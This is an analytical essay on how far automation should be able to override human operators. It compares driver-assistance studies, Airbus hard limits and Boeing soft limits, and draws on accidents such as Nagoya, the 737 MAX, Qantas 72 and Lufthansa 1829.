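Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, tested the mixed system with 42 drivers in four weekly sessions. The drivers had no assistance in the first session. They used the system in the second after reading a short manual, in the third after training with a more detailed manual, and in the fourth after practical training. Crashes fell from 77 in 168 hazardous manoeuvres to 26, then 8, then 0. Coming within one second of a collision counted as a crash because the simulator couldn't reliably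 register contact.

In the second session, 16 of the 26 crashes involved the fast car approaching from behind. Unaided drivers had crashed 21 times in that situation, so the resistance had helped very little. Drivers could see the car but probably misjudged its speed, and they could push through the resistance. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, had similarly found that a soft limit can become less effective when drivers reason wrongly under uncertainty.

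Automatic steering cut blind-spot crashes much more, from 35 to 9, but some remained because drivers still controlled the speed. Training may have caused much of the later improvement, but the drivers had also met the same kinds of hazard every week. The experiment had no group that practised without training, so the effects of training and practice can't be separated. A designer who relies on the final result is also assuming that ordinary buyers will be as well prepared as these drivers were after four sessions.

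### What drivers accept

If drivers can turn off a system they dislike, it won't protect them for long. Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers in simulator experiments readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept a hard limit on lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do or can't do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do.

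Another explanation is that the hard limit surprised drivers more. In *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), drivers accepted a machine acting on its own initiative as long as its actions could not surprise them. A driver who has forgotten to brake can probably understand at once why the car is slowing down, but one who believes the lane is clear has no such explanation when the steering wheel stops working. If surprise is the main problem, designers could partly solve it by explaining the intervention better, without necessarily giving up the hard limit.

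Later results are mixed. Itoh and Inagaki found that drivers accepted the hard limit as readily as the warning and the soft limit. In Alzamili's first experiment, drivers preferred automatic steering for hazards it was designed to handle and resistance for other hazards. So acceptance seems to depend partly on whether the machine is right, and drivers in most of these experiments had little reason to doubt that it was.

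In the 40-driver experiment, participants rated the mixed system highest for trust and acceptance, even though automatic steering prevented more collisions. But the simulator gave no signal when they collided, so the ratings reflect how the systems felt to use and can't show whether drivers would accept more risk in return for more control.

### The argument for always deferring to people

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) include "Defer to People", the opposite of a hard limit, among the 14 design rules in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. Like Billings, they reason that because users answer for the results, users must be able to take full control. They also say that automation shouldn't unduly influence people's judgement, which is a stricter requirement than providing an override button.

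Another of their rules is that designers should be conservative about how forcefully a machine interrupts. They rank interventions from least to most assertive: displaying information, highlighting, recommending, a hard stop that halts the user's work, and a takeover in which the machine acts without the user. A more assertive intervention can do more damage when it is misleading.

Their example of automation that didn't defer is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In the worked example, this would be a wrong intervention that does as much harm as a collision, so k would be 1 rather than less than 0.05, and a hard limit would be a very bad choice. But the same calculation favours a hard limit when wrong interventions do little harm, and a rule that always defers can't distinguish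 between the two cases.

Jalaeian and colleagues derived their rules, including this one, from a review of 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners tried them on several designs and gave feedback. They say the rules still need empirical testing. In the simulator, drivers who could push through the resistance had 10 collisions in 40 encounters, and drivers who couldn't override the steering had none. These results directly challenge the word "always" in the rule. The experiment with undetected hazards supports the rule, because the drivers there needed the authority that automatic steering had taken from them.

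The disagreement is smaller than it looks when the driver doesn't brake, because the car has no command to defer to. It can brake first and still release the brakes if the driver insists. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest this as a possible remedy for mistaken automatic braking. As in the HAVEit project, the driver then has authority but may not be able to use it well.

When the driver and the machine disagree about a lane change, the best choice depends on how often the machine is wrong, how serious its errors are, and how likely the driver is to have information that it lacks. Inagaki expects the best solution to vary between domains. One that works for aircraft may not suit cars, because pilots train regularly on their automation and many drivers never read the manual.

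## Choosing between hard and soft limits in aircraft

The two biggest makers of airliners chose opposite designs. Airbus gave hard limits to the A320, which entered service in 1988, and Boeing gave soft limits to the 777 a few years later. Ron Rogers, who flew the A320, compared the two designs for ALPA, a large union of North American airline pilots, in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999). He wanted pilots to have final authority. John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, defended the hard limits in an Aviation Today article that presented both men's arguments. Most of what they said can be checked against flight tests, arithmetic and accident records.

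### Pulling back in an A320 and in a 777

Suppose an A320 is descending fast with its flaps retracted and all its systems working, so Normal Law applies. The pilot gets a terrain warning and pulls the sidestick, a short lever beside the seat, back to its stop.

1. The computers treat the full pull as a request for the greatest load factor and move the elevator until the aircraft reaches 2.5 g. With the flaps out, the figure is 2 g.
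2. The aircraft starts to climb and slows down. Because the stalling speed rises with the load factor, an A320 that stalls at 150 knots in level flight needs about 240 knots to make 2.5 g. Below that speed, the angle of attack becomes the limit that matters.
3. Past a set angle of attack, the stick's position stands for an angle and no longer for a load factor. Full back gives the largest angle that Airbus allows, a little short of the stall.
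4. Meanwhile the computers retract the speed brakes (panels on the wing that add drag) and raise the engines to takeoff thrust.

The pilot feels the extra weight but can't feel the limit through the stick, because its simple springs push back equally hard whether or not a limit is active. Holding the stick fully to one side banks the aircraft to 67 degrees and no further. A level turn at that angle takes about 2.5 g, so the bank and load limits match. If the speed goes a few knots over the maximum, the computers raise the nose, and the pilot can't fully cancel this by pushing the stick forward.

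A 777 pilot in the same descent pulls a conventional control column, and computers make it feel heavier as the load factor rises. The pilot can still pull past 2.5 g, and Rogers notes that there is no warning at that point. As the aircraft slows, a bar on the display shows how far the nose can rise before the stall warning, which shakes the column. A pilot who keeps pulling hard despite these cues can stall the aircraft.

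| | Airbus A320, Normal Law | Boeing 777, normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Stops at 2.5 g, or 2 g with flaps out | Column gets heavier; no stop |
| Angle of attack | Stops short of the stall | Column gets heavier, then shakes; the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Bank | Stops at 67 degrees; returns to 33 if the pilot lets go | Wheel resists beyond about 35 degrees; returns to 30 if the pilot lets go |
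| Excess speed | Computers raise the nose | Pilot has to keep pushing forward |
| Removing the limits | No single switch | One guarded switch on the overhead panel |

The 777's switch bypasses the limits by turning off the primary flight computers. An Airbus crew can do something similar only by shutting down several computers, though certain failures also remove the limits. A gust can push either aircraft past 2.5 g because the limits apply only to what the pilot commands.

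Airbus's choice of hard limits may have been practical as well as philosophical. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the test organisation Calspan suggesting that rising force works poorly as a warning on a control that moves only a short distance. Airbus had chosen a sidestick, which is such a control, so it may have had little option but hard limits.

### The strength above 2.5 g

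Airliners have a safety margin above 2.5 g and shouldn't break below about 3.8 g. Rogers wanted pilots to be able to use that margin, because he would rather bend an aircraft than crash it. He thought it conceivable that an intact A320 would hit the ground while limited to 2.5 g when pulling slightly more would have saved it.

He also tried to show that the true reserve is larger. An A320 at its takeoff weight of 169,750 pounds carries a load of 424,375 pounds at 2.5 g, and 636,562 pounds with the 50 percent margin. If it has burned fuel and weighs 130,000 pounds, the same load corresponds to

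636,562 / 130,000 ≈ 4.9 g

Rogers concedes, citing an Airbus engineering executive, that no engineering analysis supports this figure. One problem is that some loads don't depend on the aircraft's total weight. The mount of a two-tonne engine carries nearly ten tonnes at 4.9 g, no matter how much fuel is in the tanks.

The structure does have a 3.8 g reserve, but it has to hold that load for only three seconds and may be left permanently bent. The reserve is also needed for other things, such as gusts and weak material. Pilots with full authority over the controls can exceed what a structure will bear. In November 2001 an American Airlines A300, an older Airbus without these limits, lost its tail fin after the pilot repeatedly moved the rudder, and everyone on board died.

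How much height would the reserve save? If an aircraft pulls out of a dive at a steady speed and load factor, the height it loses is

height lost = (V² / g) · ln[(n − cos θ) / (n − 1)]

where n is the load factor and θ the angle of the dive. From a 30-degree dive at 350 knots, a pull of 2.5 g costs about 930 feet. At 3 g the loss is about 700 feet, and at 3.8 g about 510. So in a steep dive near the ground Rogers has a strong case. He adds a simulated upset (an unintended extreme attitude) in a Boeing 727, where the recovery peaked at 3.5 to 4 g. The aircraft lost over 5,000 feet and levelled out less than 5,000 feet above the ground, and he expected a 2.5 g limit to have made the loss significantly greater.

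### Escaping from terrain

Most aircraft that fly into hills are not in steep dives. They are descending normally, in cloud or darkness, with a crew that has lost track of where it is. Here the comparison comes out differently. From nearly level flight, the height gained in the first few seconds of a pull is roughly

height gained ≈ ½ · (n − 1) · g · t²

After three seconds, a 2.5 g pull-up gains about 217 feet and a 3 g pull-up about 290. The extra 70 feet could matter, since Aviation Today puts the usual margin between survival and death in such accidents at 100 feet. But a pilot who starts half a second late and pulls 3 g gains about 200 feet in the same three seconds, less than a pilot who pulls 2.5 g without the delay.

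Pilots have a reason to hesitate, because an airliner usually has no g meter and few crews have ever felt anything near 2.5 g. Rogers himself says that the fear of overstressing a conventional aircraft can delay a recovery. He thinks fly-by-wire might have changed the outcome of the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The investigators found that if the pitch had followed the best angle of attack perfectly, the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point where it hit the mountain. Following that angle by hand is very hard when the column is shaking and the speed is changing, whereas an A320 pilot gets it by holding the stick against its stop.

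ALPA's committee tested the two designs in real aircraft, an A330-200 at Toulouse and a 777-300 at Seattle. Pilots flew simulated terrain escapes with the gentle pull taught for conventional aircraft (3 degrees of pitch per second) and with more aggressive pulls.

- When the pilots made a set input and let the aircraft respond, neither design had a distinct advantage.
- When they had to reach and hold a target, they got there sooner and more consistently in the A330.
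- Full back stick beat the gentle pull in the A330, with no greater risk of exceeding a limit and no special training.
- In the 777, an aggressive pull to 17.5 degrees nose-up generally beat the gentle pull too.
- The 777 could reach higher pitch rates and more g, so it spent less time below its starting height, but it didn't necessarily lose less height.

The committee still preferred soft limits. It called this a subjective judgement, based on the chance of a situation the designers hadn't foreseen. I find the flight results more persuasive because they went against the committee's preference.

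Until the tests behind ALPA's finding, none of the American airlines flying fly-by-wire Airbuses used the full-back-stick escape that Airbus recommended, because none thought it prudent. When crews don't trust a hard limit, they lose its main benefit but are still subject to its drawbacks.

### The override button

Rogers wanted to combine the two designs by giving pilots Airbus's easy access to the limit and a button on the stick for going beyond it. In his paper, the button turns off all the protections. In the version that Aviation Today describes, one press raises the limit from 2.5 to 3 g and a second raises it to 3.5 g.

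Lauber objected that another half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". An A320 that stalls at 150 knots in level flight stalls at about 260 knots when it pulls 3 g, so a pilot already pulling 2.5 g at 245 knots would stall the aircraft by pulling 3 g. But that can happen only if the button also removes the limit on angle of attack. If it raised only the load limit, the computers would still stop the pull short of the stall. On a slow approach, raising the load limit would have no effect, because the wing can't produce even 2.5 g at that speed. Lauber's objection is therefore strong against the button in Rogers's paper but weak against the half-g version.

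Lauber also objected that pilots would need training on the button and that no data existed on which to base it. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career, so he saw no sense in letting pilots enter an unfamiliar regime in an emergency. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the 777, whose pilots can pull more than 2.5 g with no more practice and no gauge, a risk that Boeing accepted and Airbus did not.

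Lauber also compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop the aircraft better by releasing the wheels even while the pilot is pressing the pedals. Rogers replied that pilots can switch anti-skid off.

Boeing uses some hard limits too. On both the 777 and some A319s, engine software holds thrust below what the engine can produce, and the crew can't get the rest even in an emergency. One airline had its A319 engines set to 22,000 pounds of thrust, although the aircraft's certificate allowed 23,500. In simulated windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push an aircraft into the ground, A320s with the weaker of two engine settings lost an average of 495 feet and those with the stronger lost 395. In a similar test of the 777, the figures were 380 and 200 feet. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90 had a soft limit, which let the pilot get emergency thrust by pushing the throttles through a gate.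 Rogers objected to both Boeing's and Airbus's thrust limits. The risk of stalls doesn't undercut his argument here, though too much thrust can make some aircraft hard to control.

### The China Airlines 747

Both men cited the same accident. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot tried to hold height and heading with the ailerons while the speed fell. The captain was preoccupied with the engine and didn't use the rudder to counter the uneven thrust. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The pull-out reached about 5 g and tore off large parts of the tail. The crew landed at San Francisco. All 274 people on board survived, and *China Airlines Flight 006* lists 24 injured, two of them seriously. The aircraft flew again after repairs,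 according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985*.

Rogers read this as proof that a crew may need twice the design limit. Lauber thought an Airbus would not have reached that point. As an A340 slowed, its low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and lowered the nose, trading height for speed before the aircraft could roll over.

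Lauber's account of the first minutes is convincing as long as the protection is working. The protection doesn't help an aircraft that has been thrown past its limits anyway, for instance by a larger aircraft's wake. As Rogers pointed out, Airbus's software has a special control law for abnormal attitudes, so Airbus evidently expects this to happen occasionally.

But the accident doesn't prove that the crew needed 5 g. In a bad case, a vertical dive at 450 knots, the formula for dives gives a loss of about 4,000 feet for a steady 5 g pull and about 9,200 feet for a 2.5 g pull. The crew levelled out at about 9,500 feet, so losing another 5,200 feet would still have left them more than 4,000 feet above the sea. This estimate is crude, because pilots don't hold a steady load. Over the Rocky Mountains, the crew might have needed 5 g. The accident shows that one 747 survived 5 g, which is useful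 evidence about Boeing's structures, but it is weaker evidence for the override than both sides seem to have assumed.

### The landing at Bilbao

Rogers argued that designers can't foresee everything, and gave the F-16 fighter as an example. Its hard limits were based on calculations that missed a type of deep stall. Pilots who got into one didn't have enough control movement to recover, so they had to eject. The F-16 later received a manual override.

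On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board was landing at Bilbao in gusty wind. According to FlightGlobal, an updraft caught the aircraft at 200 feet, and the crew lowered the nose to compensate. At about 50 feet a downdraft hit it. The crew pulled back and then called for full thrust to abandon the landing, but the protection against high angles of attack kept the nose from coming up. Michel Brandt of Airbus estimated that the aircraft struck the runway at 1,200 feet per minute, according to a press report reposted in *Pilot Commands TOGA; A320 lands anyway*. That is twice the rate that landing gear must withstand at normal landing weight. SKYbrary's *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001* reports severe structural damage and 25 people injured in the evacuation, one seriously.

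The Spanish investigators blamed the activation of the protection under a combination of gusts, windshear and simultaneous stick movements by both pilots that was "not considered in the design", as quoted in *Iberia Flight 1456*. The software reacted to both the angle of attack and how fast it was rising. A fast rise usually means that a stall is coming, but here it came from a gust and a sharp pull on the stick.

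A soft limit would probably have let the crew raise the nose, at some risk of a real stall a few metres above the runway. Airbus kept the hard limit, so the software can still override the crew, but changed the trigger so that a rapid rise alone no longer activates the protection. In the terms used for cars, this reduced f, the rate at which the software registers a hazard that isn't there. According to FlightGlobal, this was the second modification to the same protection, so the first had not been enough.

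Events in which the limit helps are much less visible. On 20 July 2012, an Air France A321 approaching Paris lost speed without its crew noticing, until the same protection activated. The report by the French investigation agency BEA, *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), lists no damage. In the 2009 Hudson River ditching, the captain of a US Airways A320 with no working engines could hold the stick fully back without risk of stalling. Neither event would appear in a count of crashes caused or prevented by protection.

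### Accident rates

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations, the fourth being fly-by-wire aircraft with envelope protection. The rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91 percent lower in the fourth generation than in the third. The fourth generation had no such accidents in the ten years to 2025, although it made 59 percent of all flights in 2025.

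This is strong evidence that the newer aircraft lose control less often, but poor evidence for hard limits. The fourth generation also includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, though Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of the generation's flights in 2025. The ten-year window also leaves out Air France 447, an A330 that stalled over the Atlantic in 2009 after losing its stall protection.

Other things changed between the generations as well. Airbus gives credit to regulation, training and safety culture, and the fourth generation has flown mostly in later, safer decades. One rough check is to look at accidents that stall protection shouldn't affect. Fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, are 60 percent less frequent in the fourth generation. If that figure stands for everything else that improved, what remains for protection is

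0.09 / 0.40 ≈ 0.23

or a cut of about three quarters in loss-of-control accidents. It is only a guess, since Airbus attributes some of the improvement on runways to better energy management, but it is probably fairer than 91 percent.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives accident rates for two rivals that fly similar routes. The 737-600 to -900, which have conventional controls and which Airbus puts in the third generation, have had 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures and 0.16 hull losses of any kind. The A320 family, excluding its newest version, has had 0.07 and 0.17. These rates cover every cause, and the A320 entered service about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so they can't refute Airbus's claim about loss of control. But they suggest that much of the gap between generations comes from the older designs in the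 third generation.

Loss-of-control accidents are now so rare that there may never be enough of them to tell whether hard or soft limits are safer. Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026) reports that the airline association IATA found no loss-of-control accidents on any aircraft type in 2025, only the second year on record without one.

### What the industry and regulators accept

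The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings together American regulators and industry to choose safety measures. Its analysts identified envelope protection as the most effective way to prevent future loss-of-control accidents. In its *Implementation Plan for Flight Envelope Protection in New Airplane Designs* (SE040, 2003), CAST asks manufacturers to protect new designs against low speed, high angles of attack, uneven thrust and excessive bank, "using hard or soft limits". The China Airlines 747 lacked protection against uneven thrust. The plan's list doesn't include load factor, the limit Rogers and Lauber argued about most.

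SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022) marks the measure as completed, after Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier agreed to include protection in future designs. CAST expected little effect at first, because new designs take many years to become a large part of the fleet. It also made an allowance for turboprops, for which the technology didn't exist. A later CAST measure on bank-angle protection, SE202, closed because manufacturers had already done what it called for.

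Regulators have certified these systems one aircraft at a time. The FAA (2007) found its ordinary standards inadequate for the sidesticks and protection limits on Dassault's Falcon 7X business jet, so it wrote special conditions, which are extra requirements for a single model. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2013) for the Embraer EMB-550 gave the same reason. A manufacturer must therefore satisfy the regulator that its particular limits are safe, and neither hard nor soft limits have become mandatory.

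Airliners with hard limits and those with soft limits are both still in production. Airbus has extended its hard limits. Airbus's *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes free software updates that bring older models closer to the standard of the A350, the company's newest large airliner. One update limits how far the pilot can raise the nose in Alternate Law, where the older software had no pitch protection.

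## Giving crews a way to stop automation that is wrong

At Bilbao, the software responded wrongly to a real gust. Flight computers can also push the nose down in smooth air because a sensor has frozen or a stored value has changed. The crew then needs a way to stop them, and designers can provide four.

The crudest way to override automation is to push or pull the controls hard enough to overpower it, while it stays engaged and keeps working. A designer can also make the pilot's opposing input disconnect the automation, so that a hard pull on the control column turns off the autopilot. A dedicated switch, such as the thumb button on most control wheels, disconnects it without any pulling. If no switch exists for the function that has gone wrong, the crew can cut its power or data by pulling a circuit breaker or shutting down a unit that feeds it.

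| Means | What the crew must know | How fast it works | How strong they must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpowering by force | Whether the automation will keep adding to its command | At once, but only while the pilot keeps pushing | Stronger than the automation |
| Opposing input that disconnects | Nothing beforehand; afterwards, that the automation is off | About a second | Enough to pass a set threshold |
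| Dedicated switch | Which system is at fault and which switch stops it | A second for a thumb button, longer for a switch elsewhere | Hardly at all for the switch, perhaps very for flying what is left |
| Cutting power or data | How the system works and what else will stop with it | Often minutes | Hardly at all, but somebody has to hold the aircraft meanwhile |

Letting an opposing input disconnect the automation seems the best of these, because it makes a frightened pilot's instinctive reaction the right command. But people can trigger it by accident. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar was busy with a landing-gear light over the Florida Everglades. Investigators believed that one of them leaned on the control column and switched off the altitude hold. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and the crash killed 101 people.

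### Pushing against the autopilot at Nagoya

The elevator handles quick changes of pitch. It is hinged to the horizontal stabiliser, a much larger surface that can tilt as a whole. Tilting the stabiliser, called trimming, takes over a steady load so that the pilot needn't keep pushing or pulling on the controls. A badly trimmed stabiliser can produce more force than the elevator can counter.

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with 271 people on board and the first officer flying by hand. The sequence below, with times in seconds, comes from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

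- **0:** At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which adds thrust and selects go-around mode, the mode for abandoning a landing.
- **13:** Both autopilots came on, still in go-around mode. They tried to climb while the first officer, on the captain's instructions, pushed the control wheel forward to get back down to the approach path.
- **13 to 31:** The autopilots trimmed the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The first officer's pushing moved the elevator the other way.
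- **44:** The first officer disconnected the autopilots. Two seconds later he told the captain that he still couldn't push the nose down.
- **52:** An automatic function that guards against stalls added thrust. On this aircraft more thrust raises the nose.
- **58:** The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward. Eight seconds later he gave up the landing and called for full thrust.
- **75:** The nose was 40 degrees up and the speed had fallen to 115 knots. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground at about 100 seconds, killing 264 people.

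The first officer was strong enough to move the elevator against the autopilots, but his pushing did not stop them from trimming. The longer he pushed, the further they moved the stabiliser in the opposite direction. The switch then stopped the autopilots but left the stabiliser where they had put it, so the crew still had to trim it back. The captain did so only in short bursts, probably because he didn't know how far it had moved. Neither pilot got a warning about its movement.

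Pilots could have learned about the trimming from the operating manual, although the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found the manual's descriptions of the automatic flight system unclear. The designers also knew about it, since crews had got into three similar situations by 1991. Airbus had offered airlines a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The commission included both facts among its twelve causes. French, Taiwanese, Japanese and American authorities all ordered the change within months.

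The commission also asked China Airlines for more training but doubted that training could be enough. It argued that people think less well under stress and that routine training can only partly prepare them for functions they rarely use. It therefore wanted the design reviewed to account for how pilots behave in an emergency.

### What the autopilot rule requires

The old American rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, would not have prevented this. Its text, preserved in the FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (2022), required an autopilot that pilots could disengage "quickly and positively". The first officer at Nagoya could do so, and disengaged the autopilots 31 seconds after they came on.

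The FAA rewrote the rule in 2006. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reported that the new version was closer to the European rules and to what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, had advocated. After Nagoya, the NTSB had asked that the A300's autopilot disconnect when pilots applied a set force, at any altitude and in any mode.

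The current text, which eCFR's *Flight guidance system* (2026) reproduces, deals with several means of override:

- Each pilot must have a quick disengagement control on the control wheel, and one for the automatic throttle on the thrust levers.
- Under the override clause, an autopilot must not become dangerous when the crew pushes or pulls against it.
- Pilots must be able to move the thrust levers against the automatic throttle without excessive force.
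- Both pilots must see and hear a distinct warning when the autopilot disengages, which addresses the Everglades problem.
- Even in rare conditions, recovering from the jolt of a disengagement must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Another rule sets the forces, which for pitch is 75 pounds with two hands for a short time.

The override clause specifies a result but not how to achieve it, so an autopilot that stays engaged can comply if it doesn't trim against the pilot. *SE032*, a CAST measure on autoflight design, more specifically calls for autopilots that yield to significant force on the controls.

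The rule is vague about response time. It forbids hazardous deviations after a malfunction but "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". What counts as reasonable depends on whether the pilot understands what is happening, and most 737 MAX pilots had no chance to understand it.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted further forward and higher. Near a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trimmed the stabiliser nose-down at high angles of attack when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The autopilot rule did not cover MCAS because it worked only with the autopilot off. A separate rule for systems of this kind, 14 CFR 25.672, lets a designer count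 on pilots to overcome a failure by moving the controls "in the normal sense", which here means pulling back when the nose drops.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610, which had been miscalibrated in an earlier repair, gave MCAS a falsely high angle. The plane crashed after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

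Three means of stopping the trim were available, and each had a flaw.

On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the automation from trimming nose-down by pulling back on the column, which cut off the trim motor. MCAS was meant to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that cut-off whenever MCAS was active. Pilots had learned that pulling back stopped the trim, and nobody told them about MCAS before the first accident.

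**The trim switch on the wheel.** Pressing it interrupted MCAS and moved the stabiliser back. But releasing it reset the software, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again if the false reading continued. At low speed each activation moved the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, regardless of where it already was. If a pilot takes back c degrees each time, then after n activations

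mistrim = n · (2.5 − c)

A pilot who takes back 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree activation seems to be coping, but after five activations the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out, the same as after one activation that nobody countered.

Two cutout switches between the pilots turned off the electric trim, after which the crew had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. On the previous 737, one of these switches stopped only the automatic trimming and left the pilots' own trim switches working, but on the MAX, either one stopped both the automatic trimming and the pilots' trim switches.

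Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, using the sequence in the first column below.

| Assumed response | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the column back | Yes | Yes |
| Trim until the force is gone | Corrected more than 20 times; the last corrections were too short | Corrected twice, leaving the aircraft out of trim |
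| Use the cutout switches | No | Yes, after the second activation |
| Turn the trim wheel by hand | Not reached | Couldn't turn it at high speed; restored electric power, and MCAS activated again |

The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that the assessment had tested an unexpected movement of the stabiliser by itself, but a failed sensor does much more than move the stabiliser. From about the moment they left the ground, both crews had a shaking column, which warns of an imminent stall, and unreliable speed and altitude readings. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser also described continuous movement, whereas this stabiliser stopped every time the pilot trimmed and then started again. A congressional inquiry later found that, years before the accidents, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

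The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and used the cutout switches, helped by a third pilot riding in the cockpit. They landed safely. The procedure could work, but only if the crew thought of it in time. After Lion Air, the FAA ordered airlines to give every crew the procedure. The Ethiopian pilots followed its first part, but that wasn't enough, partly because the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads on the stabiliser kept the trim wheel from turning. The section on blame covers the difficulties that both accident crews met. For a designer, the most important point is that the safety case relied on everyone who might ever fly the aircraft diagnosing the fault quickly and correctly.

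### Limiting what the automation can do

Boeing's redesign, which the FAA (2020) reviewed for more than 22 months, changed the assumption as well as the software.

1. MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
2. It activates once for each high-angle event. Pressing the trim switch no longer resets it, and it can't act again until the angle has come down.
3. It stops trimming at a point that leaves the pilot enough elevator to control the nose with the column alone.
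4. The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands and shut down a wrong one.

The third change expresses the general principle most directly. However wrong the automation is, it must stop while the crew can still counter it with the ordinary controls:

worst mistrim the automation can cause < mistrim the elevator can overcome

The original MCAS design on the Boeing 737 MAX did not limit the total nose-down stabiliser movement, so after enough activations a crew that only pulled back could lose control. With a limit, a crew that never identifies the fault can still fly the aircraft by pulling back. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how promptly the crew performs a special procedure. The review found another, extremely remote failure inside a flight control computer where safety did depend on a prompt crew response, so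 Boeing added a fourth change.

The agency also arranged for tests on a mock-up to measure how much force people could apply to the trim wheel. Boeing added or revised eight procedures, and pilots had to take new training. These steps help, but they don't replace the limit.

Keeping automation weak enough for a crew to overpower limits the good it can do as well as the harm. A single comparison between two sensors also can't show which is right, so the aircraft loses MCAS altogether when they disagree. Boeing could accept that loss because MCAS only adjusted how the column felt in conditions that airliners rarely meet. Airbus deliberately departs from the principle with hard limits designed to override a pilot's pull, so a crew with false data may be unable to overpower the automation.

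### False data behind a hard limit

On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Indian Ocean when its nose suddenly dropped. More than 100 people were injured. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but at first the aircraft did not respond.

The A330 has three air-data units that each supply an angle of attack, and one of them was sending false spikes. To guard against such spikes, the flight computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds when one value jumped away from the others, then returned to the live data. If a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it. *Single Event Upset*, an article from STCE, a Belgian centre for solar research, quotes the Australian investigators, who blamed the combination of this "design limitation" and the faulty unit. The computers responded to a stall that didn't exist, and the aircraft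 pitched down twice within a few minutes.

The false command lasted less than two seconds, so it was over before the captain could have considered using any switch. Airbus rewrote the algorithm and, as a stopgap, told crews how to switch off a unit that behaved this way. That December, the crew of another Qantas A330 with the same failure switched the unit off, and the aircraft did not pitch down. This is a weak test of the procedure, because the spikes had to be so unluckily timed to cause a pitch-down that the aircraft would probably have been fine anyway. Investigators knew of only one such event in 28 million flight hours, which also suggests that ordinary testing had little chance of finding the flaw.

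The crew of Lufthansa Flight 1829 had more time but a harder problem. On 5 November 2014, the A321 was climbing out of Bilbao towards Munich when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at nearly the same angle, a little over 4 degrees. Because those two agreed, the flight computers rejected the third, which was correct. The angle at which the stall protection takes over gets smaller as an aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound. Near 31,000 feet, it fell below the frozen reading, and the computers pushed the nose down.

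The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The captain stopped the descent by pulling back, but had to keep the stick about half way back to stay level. Letting go would have started another descent. Turning off the autopilot doesn't fix this, because the protection still works without it, and an A320-family aircraft has no single switch to turn off its limits. The crew consulted the airline's technicians and eventually switched off air data on the overhead panel. Without enough consistent data, the computers dropped to Alternate Law, which lacks this hard limit, and the stick worked normally again.

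Here cutting off data worked well as an override for people who understood the control laws and had height to spare. Nobody could expect a crew at 1,000 feet to do it. In December 2014 the European regulator, EASA, made the improvised fix an emergency procedure, telling crews to keep one air-data unit on and switch off the other two. Its directive warned that in the worst case even full back stick would not stop the descent. Airbus later improved the software's detection of blocked vanes.

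A designer can make a hard limit tolerable either by making false data less likely to reach it or by giving the crew a quick way to remove it. Airbus has relied mainly on better detection of false data. A guarded switch like the 777's would have saved the Lufthansa crew a good deal of thought, but it would not have helped the crew of Qantas 72.

### The JetBlue pitch-down of October 2025

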